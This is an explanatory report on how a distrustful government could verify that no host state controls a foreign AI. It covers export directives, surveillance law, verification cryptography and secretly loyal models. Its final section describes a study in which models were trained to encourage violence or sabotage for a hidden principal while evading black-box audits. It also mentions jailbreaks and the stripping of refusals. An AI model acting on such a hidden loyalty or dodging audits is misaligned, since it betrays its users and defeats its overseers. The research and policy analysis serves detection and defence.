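# Verifying that no single state controls a globally deployed AI

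## What it means for one state to control an AI used worldwide

People in almost every country use the most capable AI systems, but a single company builds, runs and changes each one, and a single government makes the laws that company obeys. A state controls such a system if its government, or engineers working for it, can use the system for the state's own ends at the expense of users elsewhere. Whether the developer could prove to a distrustful foreign government that nobody has done this is partly a legal question and partly a technical one, and it has much in common with arms control.

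A finance ministry might use a language model to summarise tax appeals, draft regulations and search its own software for security holes. A company in a rival country trained the model, runs it in data centres there and replaces it with a newer version every few months. The ministry sends text over the internet and gets text back. Its officials can test the answers and may find them excellent, but they cannot see who else reads their questions or whether next month's version will resemble this month's. The host could be the United States and the ministry Chinese, or the other way round. Most other governments are in the ministry's position with one of those two countries as host, because together the two hold about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Access can also end without warning, as it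 did for government users of two American models in allied countries in June 2026, after a US directive to the models' developer, Anthropic.

The ministry depends on a language model, which consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn one text into another. In training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well and gives the kind of answer the developer prefers. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run or alter the model. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller scale, that changes how a finished model behaves. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before each user's message, often where the user can't see them. Replacing the prompt changes the model's behaviour immediately without changing the weights. An update is any later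 change to the weights, prompt or surrounding software.

A host state is any state whose law and police reach the developer or its data centres, so a company with servers abroad may have more than one. A rival power is a state that distrusts the host and wants proof that the host does not control the AI. In any check between them, the prover makes a claim about its AI and the verifier checks it. The prover is normally the developer, with the host state involved indirectly. Assurance is evidence that the verifier can check for itself.

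### The means of control

A state can control an AI most directly by giving orders to its developer. A court or security agency can require the company to hand over records, refuse a customer or change its product, and employees may help their government without being ordered to. Private ownership does little to reassure a rival state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, notes that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. It adds that such a belief matters even if it is mistaken.

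A host state can also leave the model unchanged but cut off the ministry's access to it, or have the company give the ministry a weaker one.

If a state has the weights, its security service could also run a copy in private and remove the model's refusals. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model decline certain requests. A rival therefore has to ask about every copy in use today as well as the model the developer first built.

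A state could also control a model through dispositions trained into it. A secret loyalty is a deliberately instilled, undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of one actor, called the model's principal. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Researchers have studied both in models built for that purpose. Running the model on the ministry's own servers would not remove them. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building search systems that need no foreign provider, warns that developers may retrain a downloaded model until it behaves well on every evaluation and still not know whether its hidden backdoors are gone. A model's behaviour also doesn't reveal what caused it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that is open to malicious use, where an outsider would want to know whether someone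 removed its safeguards by fine-tuning or the safeguards were never good enough.

A state can also control a model through later updates and instructions, even if the model had no disposition to favor that state when it was inspected. An inspection of one version therefore does not cover the next.

Finally, whoever runs the chips and data centres may be able to read what passes through them, or swap one model for another and report that nothing has changed. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) states that a compromise at any layer of the infrastructure spreads upward and limits control at the layers above, however sound those layers are. It distinguishes legal sovereignty (formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access) from operational sovereignty (the ability to observe and act on what the machines do). For example, a contract can give the ministry rights over a server that only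 the host's engineers can inspect.

| Means of control | What the host state could do | What a rival would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to the developer | Compel or persuade the company to act against foreign users, perhaps in secret | Legal limits that hold in practice, or a design under which obeying the order would achieve nothing |
| Access and shutdown | Cut users off, ration them or serve them a weaker model | A working copy, or a share in the off switch, that the host cannot take back |
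| Custody of the weights | Run or alter a private copy | An account of every usable copy, and proof that no one party can unlock the weights alone |
| Dispositions trained into the model | Make the model favour the state, always or on a trigger | Training data, code and records that demonstrably produced these weights, and tests able to catch a hidden loyalty |
| Later updates and instructions | Change the model's behaviour after an inspection | Proof that the version now answering is the version inspected, and notice of every change |
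| Chips and data centres | Read users' messages, substitute another model, falsify reports | Evidence from hardware that the host could not have forged |

The means of control overlap. An order to the developer usually takes effect through one of the others, so a rival that could block all five might care much less about the host state's laws. Good laws alone would not be enough, because they offer no protection against an engineer who ignores them.

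Some entries in the right-hand column show that the host has not acted, and some show that it cannot act. Evidence that nobody trained a loyalty into the AI would satisfy a rival. Evidence that the host has never used the off switch would offer little reassurance, because the host may need to use it only once, in a crisis, so the remedy has to remove the host's power to use it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on proposed devices that would enforce agreed rules on AI chips, describes two ways of doing so. A developer could irrevocably share a model to protected devices in other states, and those states could then use the model in private. Or each of two blocs of states could hold a licence that the other's AI chips need in order to run, so each could disable much of the other's computing. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that hardware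 of this kind might take several more years to develop.

### Control, safety and bias

The claim that no single state controls an AI is narrower than the claim that the AI is safe, and neither implies the other. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, scheduled the weights of its model Kimi K3 for public release in July 2026. Once a foreign user has downloaded the weights, no government can switch off that copy remotely. Yet a joint assessment by British and American government institutes, described by Woodward and Rogoyski, found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Conversely, a model might refuse every dangerous request and never deceive a user, while its host state keeps the power to withdraw it from any country.

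Bias is separate from both safety and control. A model that learned mainly from one country's newspapers may lean towards that country's view of a border dispute even if no official asked for it. The ministry may well object to this defect, but it isn't evidence that anyone is steering the model. Even if a model treats every dispute even-handedly today, the ministry can't infer from this who will write tomorrow's system prompt. Claims about safety, neutrality and control need different tests, so a developer can't answer a question about control with a good score for safety or neutrality.

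### Early statements of the worry

The idea that an AI should not belong to one party predates the systems it now applies to, and the people who first proposed it had in mind machines far more intelligent than humans. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed that such a machine should act on what humanity as a whole would wish with more knowledge and reflection, wherever those wishes agree. Yudkowsky wrote that its programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", and he wanted a design that gave living people no motive to fight over it.

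Yudkowsky's argument for the last point is a thought experiment. Suppose that the programmers are brilliant members of al-Qaeda who fear ruining the future through an error they cannot see. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was programming the same machine. Telling him to follow the Qur'an is useless, since he would never do it. To persuade him, they need advice that he would also want them to follow, so it cannot name either side. Yudkowsky thinks this reasoning would lead to a rule that includes everyone in the world. He partly concedes that the argument is limited. It works only on people who suspect they may be wrong, he sets aside those who want to rule, and he says he does not know whether the cautious projects would still find something to fight over.

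In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a common good principle, under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. One reason is fairness, because a project that might end in catastrophe endangers people who never consented to it. Another is prudence, because people have less reason to fight over who develops it first if everyone can expect a share whoever succeeds. Bostrom warned that oversight by a single government could leave one nation with all the gains. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which 1,200 researchers in AI and robotics signed, explicitly added that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

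These are statements about what the builders of an AI ought to intend, but a rival government has to judge what they did. Bostrom recognized this problem and wrote that his principle would in time need to be sharpened into specific requirements that others could verify.

### Proving an absence

The easiest reply for the host state is to promise not to exploit its position. International relations scholars call such statements cheap talk, because a government that means to break the promise can make it as easily as one that means to keep it. Patell and Guest show that gestures that require a real sacrifice can fail as well. A state with aggressive plans gains more from its rival's trust than a restrained state does, so it will make any sacrifice the restrained state would make. Intentions also change when officials do. Patell and Guest's reasoning concerns an AI powerful enough to threaten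 another country's survival. It applies less strongly to a ministry that uses a foreign AI for tax appeals, where the host would gain less by cheating and a developer caught at it might lose its foreign customers. They also suggest that a rival unsure of the danger may need only somewhat more confidence, well short of proof. But a promise gives the ministry nothing to inspect. The distrust is also mutual. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, quote the American vice president, JD Vance, doubting that China would pause its AI development if the United States did. In place of trust, they ask for evidence of compliance that nobody can counterfeit and that several parties can audit independently.

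Such evidence is hard to produce because the claim is negative. Patell and Guest argue that, to be sure American AI would not serve against them, adversaries would have to believe that the systems they know of lack the ability or the propensity to do so, and that there are no capable systems they do not know of. The ministry would similarly have to believe that its own model carries no hidden loyalty and that no altered copy runs somewhere else. A clean test cannot prove such a claim, though one counterexample would refute it. If a hidden behaviour appears on a fraction *p* of inputs, then *n* random tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If it appears on one input in a million, ten thousand tests will all miss it about 99 times in 100, and somebody who plants a trigger can make the behaviour far rarer.

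Some negative claims are easier to verify than others. "This machine is running this file and no other" concerns a closed set of things, and a verifier with the right instruments could in principle check them all. "No other copy exists anywhere" is an open claim, because there is no complete list of places to check. Much of the technical work on assurance tries to replace an open claim with a closed one, for instance by showing that the weights leave the developer's machines only in encrypted form. Even then, a visit without instruments is not enough. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse observe that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, whereas a computation leaves no physical trace on the chip that performed it.

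No developer will give a verifier full access to its model, though that would be the most obvious way to check who controls it. A verifier who can copy the weights can run the model, alter it and learn how to build the next one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that transparency on this scale could compromise national security and speed the transfer of technology between competitors. An inspector trusted by both sides could examine everything and report only the conclusion, but the paper considers it extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust with that much access.

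The check must therefore convince the verifier while revealing almost nothing else. Cryptographers formalize this requirement as a zero-knowledge proof, in which a true claim passes, a false one has a negligible chance of passing, and the verifier learns only that the claim is true. For large AI models, such proofs still require too much computation for all but narrow uses. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a more practical arrangement. As the prover runs its computations, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which are short fingerprints that commit the prover to specific data without disclosing them. The prover later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The fingerprints show whether these are the original data, the verifier's program runs on them there, and only the result leaves. Both parties can read the program beforehand, whereas they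 can't inspect what a human inspector remembers.

The verifier also has secrets to protect. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a prover who has seen the questions can train the model to pass. Both sides can still read the program's code if the test questions, like the model's weights, stay private. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange in which each side kept its data from the other. It relied on confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that shields data while the chip processes it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for ordinary commercial models. But its designers did not build it to withstand a great power, and he would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

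## How a government can direct an AI company on its territory

In June 2026, the US, Anthropic's host state, issued a directive that cut off two of the company's models. The government did not publish the order at the time, but reporters obtained copies and Anthropic described it publicly, so outsiders can follow most of what happened.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use for hacking, was available to the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work on computer security. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported that Anthropic would need an individual licence before giving either model to any foreigner anywhere, and could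 face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, republished in the Straits Times).

American export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, stresses that the directive applied inside the country as well as abroad. The directive covered a tax official in Paris, a Chinese student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so late on 12 June it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

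Lutnick gave a legal ground but few facts. He wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, drawing on Reuters). The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed their finding to officials (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another explanation, that a China-linked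 group had gained access to Mythos, but it rests on a single source and Anthropic says nobody raised it.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Its later tests supported the objection, since every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Whoever was right about the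 danger, the government needed only a letter without supporting evidence to make Anthropic withdraw a product that, by the company's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. A letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

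Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company worked closely with the government on it. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic also committed to give government agencies early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. It presented these commitments as its own proposals and a continuation of earlier work, and the public record doesn't show whether officials demanded any of them. Either way, the model a foreign ministry used in July behaved differently because officials in another country had been worried in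 June.

Some limits remained after the directive ended. At that point, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still discussing its foreign partners with the government. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Such a request may restrict foreigners as effectively as a directive, and it leaves them no order to challenge.

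### What American law allows

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a section of the export regulations that lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if its product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the use of both unprecedented. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access,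 which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

A rival that had studied American export law in May 2026 could reasonably have concluded that this order was unlikely. The department has since gone further. On 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced a rule restricting remote use of advanced AI chips through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule places duties on data-centre operators outside the United States and appears to claim more power than the statute gave, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule takes effect only on official publication, which had not happened by 18 November.

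Export controls let a government stop a service, but American agencies need other laws to read what users have typed. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data it controls in response to a valid warrant or order, wherever the data is stored. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a temporary power that Congress has renewed several times since 2008, allows intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A special court approves the general procedures, and the agencies then direct companies to help and to keep the collection secret. The law covers businesses that store or process data for the public over a network, which seems to include chatbot providers. The FBI can also use a national security letter to demand certain customer records, though not the content of messages,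 and can forbid the company to disclose the demand. Companies may publish the number of such demands only in broad ranges.

A government can use these powers to obtain only data that the company has kept. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for thirty days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. This policy has a sensible safety purpose, but it also means that anyone with a valid order may be able to obtain a month of a foreign ministry's questions.

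It is much less clear whether the government can make a developer alter its product. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the lock on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, the FBI found another way to unlock the phone and dropped the case, and no higher court settled the question. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to give defence contracts priority. Nobody knows whether it could also oblige a company to retrain a model, though the Pentagon came close to testing this in February 2026.

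### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American military and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's models since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov. The contract terms barred using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon asked the company to permit all lawful uses. At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military business, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

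On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from any dealings with the company. A formal designation followed on 3 March.

The government justified these measures by describing a fear much like one a ministry might have about a foreign AI. According to Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, its lawyer told the court that Anthropic might object to something the military was doing and "manipulate the software" so that it stopped working as expected. The facts gave this fear little support. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic has no access to its models once they run in a national security system. The company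 cannot see how the department uses them and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 27 August the court ruled that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a hearing and misapplied the statute they relied on.

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under another statute, and the company lost its challenge to that designation on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation even if the supplier means well. The test depends "on what Anthropic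 does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, though other federal agencies may use it.

A rival could take some comfort from the episode, because a developer openly defied its own government at great risk to its business and won a large part of its case. But the two restrictions it insisted on would not have protected foreigners from surveillance. The same terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and carry out some intelligence collection. The Pentagon's conduct also weakens the case for asking a rival to trust a developer. It held a copy of Claude that the developer could not reach, under a contract enforceable in US courts. Beijing would have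 neither protection, and even with both, the Pentagon argued that it could not rely on the company's good faith.

### What Chinese law allows

Americans who distrust Chinese AI usually point first to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. The law doesn't list what they may ask for, so it neither mentions nor rules out altering a product. Chinese officials reply that foreigners read too much into Article 7, since Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then premier, said that China had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and never would, but a sceptical government has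 no way to check that.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and security services, and allows the authorities to restrict communications in an emergency. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or security services need data for national security. It also forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval.

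China regulates the content of models more openly than the United States does. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must keep the service's output in line with "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the company labelled it, and regulators can order corrections or suspend the service. The measures exempt services that the Chinese public can't use. But if a developer trains one model for both Chinese and foreign users, the model may behave the same way abroad, and foreigners could then find it hard to tell whether that behaviour comes from a published rule or a hidden instruction.

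The Chinese government can also stop technology exports. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms and several language technologies to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed a licence from the Chinese government to complete the sale.

| Legal power | Stop a foreigner's service | Read users' data | Change the model | May the company reveal the order? |
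|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control | Yes | No | Only indirectly, as the price of a licence | Anthropic did so the same day |
| US surveillance and disclosure orders | No | Yes | Unsettled | Often not, beyond rough totals |
| US defence procurement and production powers | Not directly | No | Threatened in 2026, never tested | Anthropic discussed the dispute openly |
| China's intelligence, cybersecurity and data laws | In some emergencies | Yes | The wording is broad enough to leave room for it | Not where intelligence work is involved |
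| China's rules for generative AI services | Only services open to the Chinese public | Inspectors can examine training data | Yes, for those same services | The rules are public, individual instructions often are not |
| China's technology export controls | Yes | No | Only indirectly, as the price of a licence | The restricted list is public |

The table omits a difference in companies' ability to challenge the government in court. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and publish its complaint. China's law on suits against the government excludes acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and the Communist Party supervises the judges. American law therefore gives companies more protection, at least if they are American.

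### Why a company's promise falls short

A developer with staff, offices and data centres in the host state cannot guarantee a promise never to cut the ministry off, read its files or tamper with its model, however sincerely it makes that promise. The host government can order it to do any of these things, or change the law to give itself that power. The company must then obey, win in the host's own courts or face the penalties. It cannot promise on the state's behalf that no order will come, so its word holds only as long as the host government allows, which is the very government a rival distrusts. In June, for example, Anthropic said publicly that it thought the directive was mistaken, but complied within hours.

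The argument shows that the promise is insufficient, but not that a state can break it easily or unnoticed. Defenders of the developer can point to several obstacles.

Courts are the most obvious of these, and they did restrain the Pentagon in California, but that judgment came six months after the ban began. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June directive. The government lifted the controls a week later. An order that a host needs for only two weeks of a crisis may expire before a judge can rule on it. Foreign users have even less protection, because the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. Anthropic's successful free-speech claim protected the company's own criticism of the government but did not protect its customers in Paris or Delhi.

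Anthropic wants a statutory process that would let the government block unsafe releases under transparent, fair rules grounded in technical facts. Hoefer sees a similar need, since one-off enforcement decisions can accumulate into a body of rules that nobody debated. Such a process would make orders more predictable and errors easier to correct. But it would also confirm the host state's authority to give those orders, and legislators usually write exceptions for national security, where a rival state would worry most.

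Publicity works well against a shutdown, because the people affected will notice it, but does little against secret data collection. Yahoo fought an American surveillance order in a closed court and lost on appeal in 2008, and the public did not learn the company's name until 2013. Some companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret orders, so that its disappearance will serve as a warning. A foreign government can learn at most that something has happened, and a court might forbid the company to withdraw the statement.

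Employees might refuse an improper order or reveal it. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, exposed its collection of data from American internet companies in 2013, but the programme had already run for about six years. A government can also limit which employees are in a position to know about an order. The June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, and they were perhaps the most likely of the staff to object on behalf of users abroad. Silence from insiders is therefore weak evidence that no improper order has been given.

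The cost to business is probably the strongest restraint on a government in ordinary times. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies has less self-destructive methods than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving them. He points out that in 2025 the administration relaxed controls on Nvidia's chips for China because it feared losing the market to Huawei. This is a good reason to doubt that a government would routinely order shutdowns, but it is a weaker one in a war or grave crisis, when the host government may value the advantage more than the revenue. The cost also falls first on the company, and Anthropic, which was preparing to go public at the time, could not veto the directive on the grounds that it would lose money.

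These obstacles offer a rival fair protection against a lasting shutdown in peacetime, but much less against secret reading of its data or a short interruption at a critical moment. The law can also obstruct inspection by the rival, which is the obvious remedy. Between 12 and 26 June, showing Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including an inspector, would have required a licence from the government under inspection. China's Data Security Law could similarly stop a developer from giving its records to a foreign enforcement agency. Any verification scheme therefore needs the host state's consent in advance, in a form that the host can't easily withdraw.

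### Guarantees from the host state

If a company cannot limit its government's power over it, perhaps the government can commit to limits itself. Reiners proposes that the United States guarantee Europeans access to its AI technology. He thinks their fears are overblown because he sees the directive as a hasty response to a suspected jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had. He also thinks these fears are driving customers away and that the United States would give up little by offering a guarantee.

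In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a supply chain for AI among allies. France had held up the decision until it received informal guarantees that members need not copy American controls on chip exports. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior official for digital policy, went to Washington to sign, and his chief request was an assurance of continued access to advanced chips and models. According to Reiners, he did not get even an informal one. American and European leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" at the G7 summit in June, but Reiners wrote in mid-October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since then. The export agency's announcement in November contained no promise of access. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has dismissed Europe's wish for technological independence as backward. The EU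 and Canada are exploring a partnership that would strengthen their bargaining position, and some Europeans are turning to Chinese models that they can run on their own machines.

The proposal would help allies more than rivals. The United States might plausibly promise France continued service, because a breach would damage their many other dealings. It has little reason to make China the same promise, which China would have little reason to believe. Even for an ally, a guarantee of access would leave the host free to read messages or change the model, unless it also prohibited those actions. A later administration could also withdraw the guarantee. A treaty with penalties would give the host more reason to comply, and a shared off switch would go further by removing the host's power to act alone.

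## Hidden loyalties and what tests of a finished model can find

A treaty could limit what the host state does in future, but it could not prevent a loyalty that somebody had already trained into the model. The ministry would therefore want to examine the model itself. Its inspectors could do a black-box audit, in which they question the model and study its answers. If they had access to the weights, they could also do a white-box audit, which examines the model's internal workings as it produces each answer. Researchers have tried both kinds of audit on models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour, so that they could tell whether an auditor had found it.

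### Loyalty, backdoor and bias

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls for research on secret loyalties as a distinct threat. In their summary of the paper, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues distinguish a secret loyalty from a bias by whether it was intended. A model that absorbed its host state's view of a border dispute from newspapers is only biased. If officials had secretly arranged for the model to favor that view, it would have a secret loyalty, though its answers might be identical word for word. If the developer had published the instruction to do so, the loyalty would be overt. Kwon and colleagues think regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny could deal with overt loyalties, since customers can object to them or leave.

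Secret loyalties vary in how broad a range of circumstances activates them and how broad a range of actions the model then takes. An ordinary backdoor is narrow in both respects. For example, the model might add one particular security hole to the ministry's software whenever a certain phrase appears in a file. A model with a loyalty that was broad in both respects could act on it during any request. It might leave a useful precedent out of a tax appeal against one of the host's companies, and the next day leave a flaw in the ministry's software unreported. A loyalty can also be narrow in one respect and broad in the other, as when a password activates it but the model then chooses its own actions. Researchers have so far publicly built only narrow loyalties, and Kwon and colleagues consider it an open question whether current methods could produce a broad one.

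Whoever plants an ordinary backdoor fixes the trigger and the response in advance, and many detection methods work by reconstructing that link. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a broad loyalty may have no such link, because the attacker supplies only a goal and the model works out what would serve it. The same essay finds some advantages for the inspector. A loyal model must somehow represent who its principal is and what would help that principal, and this may leave traces in its internal workings. There are also a limited number of plausible principals, since few governments, companies or individuals could plant such a loyalty. An inspector can at least begin to test whether a model is loyal to its host government, whereas a trigger could be almost any string of text. But testing for each possible loyalty takes a lot of work, because the inspector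 has to compare the model's conduct across many situations and separate favouritism from noise.

### Who could instil a loyalty

Executives, engineers, state agents on the staff and outsiders who taint the training data could all try to give a model a hidden loyalty. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that a sudden jump in capabilities may expose a company's executives to unprecedented temptation or pressure. It also considers ordinary employees who are recruited by foreign intelligence services, have strong ideological motives or hold a grievance. Severe legal penalties deter some of them, but an employee with legitimate access and detailed knowledge of the system is more likely to succeed than an outsider. Outsiders can plant a simple backdoor with a small number of tainted documents, but a general loyalty would probably take far more, which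 gives the developer more opportunities to notice.

A model may be secretly loyal to a state other than its host. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI systems automate AI research. A state that subverted a widely used American model could gain considerable leverage while the United States remained largely unaware. The Chinese and American governments may therefore each suspect the other of tampering with the same American model. Both governments have an interest in tests that work, although they would not trust the same testers.

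That problem already exists within one country. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that every institution now in a position to evaluate frontier models for the US government belongs to the executive branch. The executive has good reason to look for loyalties to a company or a foreign power, but no reason to look for loyalties to itself. The foundation proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress. This might reassure an American senator, but a rival power would still see the evaluator as part of the US government. It would need to run the tests itself, or at least choose them and watch them run.

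### Questioning the model

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained secretly loyal models and then tried to detect the loyalty by questioning them. They started from open Qwen-2.5 models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The principal was an unnamed politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even through violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved as normal assistants.

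The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met the condition, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most one conversation in 40 when the user did not hold such views, and in at most one in 100 when the views favoured a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then played the part of auditors with five different amounts of knowledge. They used five questioning techniques:

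- asking the model outright about its loyalty
- writing the first words of its answer and letting it continue
- doing the same with a private scratchpad in which the model plans its answer
- removing the chat format, so that the model simply continues a piece of text
- letting the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

They wrote ten prompts for each technique and collected three answers to each prompt, giving thirty answers for every combination of technique, model and level of knowledge. They checked by hand every answer that an automated judge flagged. They also ran Petri, an AI agent that audits another model through long conversations, twenty times on each model at each level of knowledge.

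| What the auditors knew | Answers that exposed the loyalty | Petri's audits |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% for every technique and model | No reliable difference from the original models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% for every technique and model | No reliable difference |
| The situation that activates this loyalty | 0% for every technique and model | No reliable difference |
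| The principal, but not the situation | Between 0% and 17%, depending on technique and model | Little or no difference |
| Both the principal and the situation | Left out of the comparison, since little remained to discover | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits |

Auditors who knew only the principal did best by asking the 7-billion-parameter model outright, which exposed the loyalty in five of thirty answers. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 34 per cent. The scratchpad technique did not work on any model. On three other versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, no technique succeeded more than once in thirty answers.

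A ministry that suspects its host government would start with more knowledge than most of these auditors had, because it already has a principal in mind. But "the host government" is a vaguer target than one named politician, and even the auditors who had the right name usually failed.

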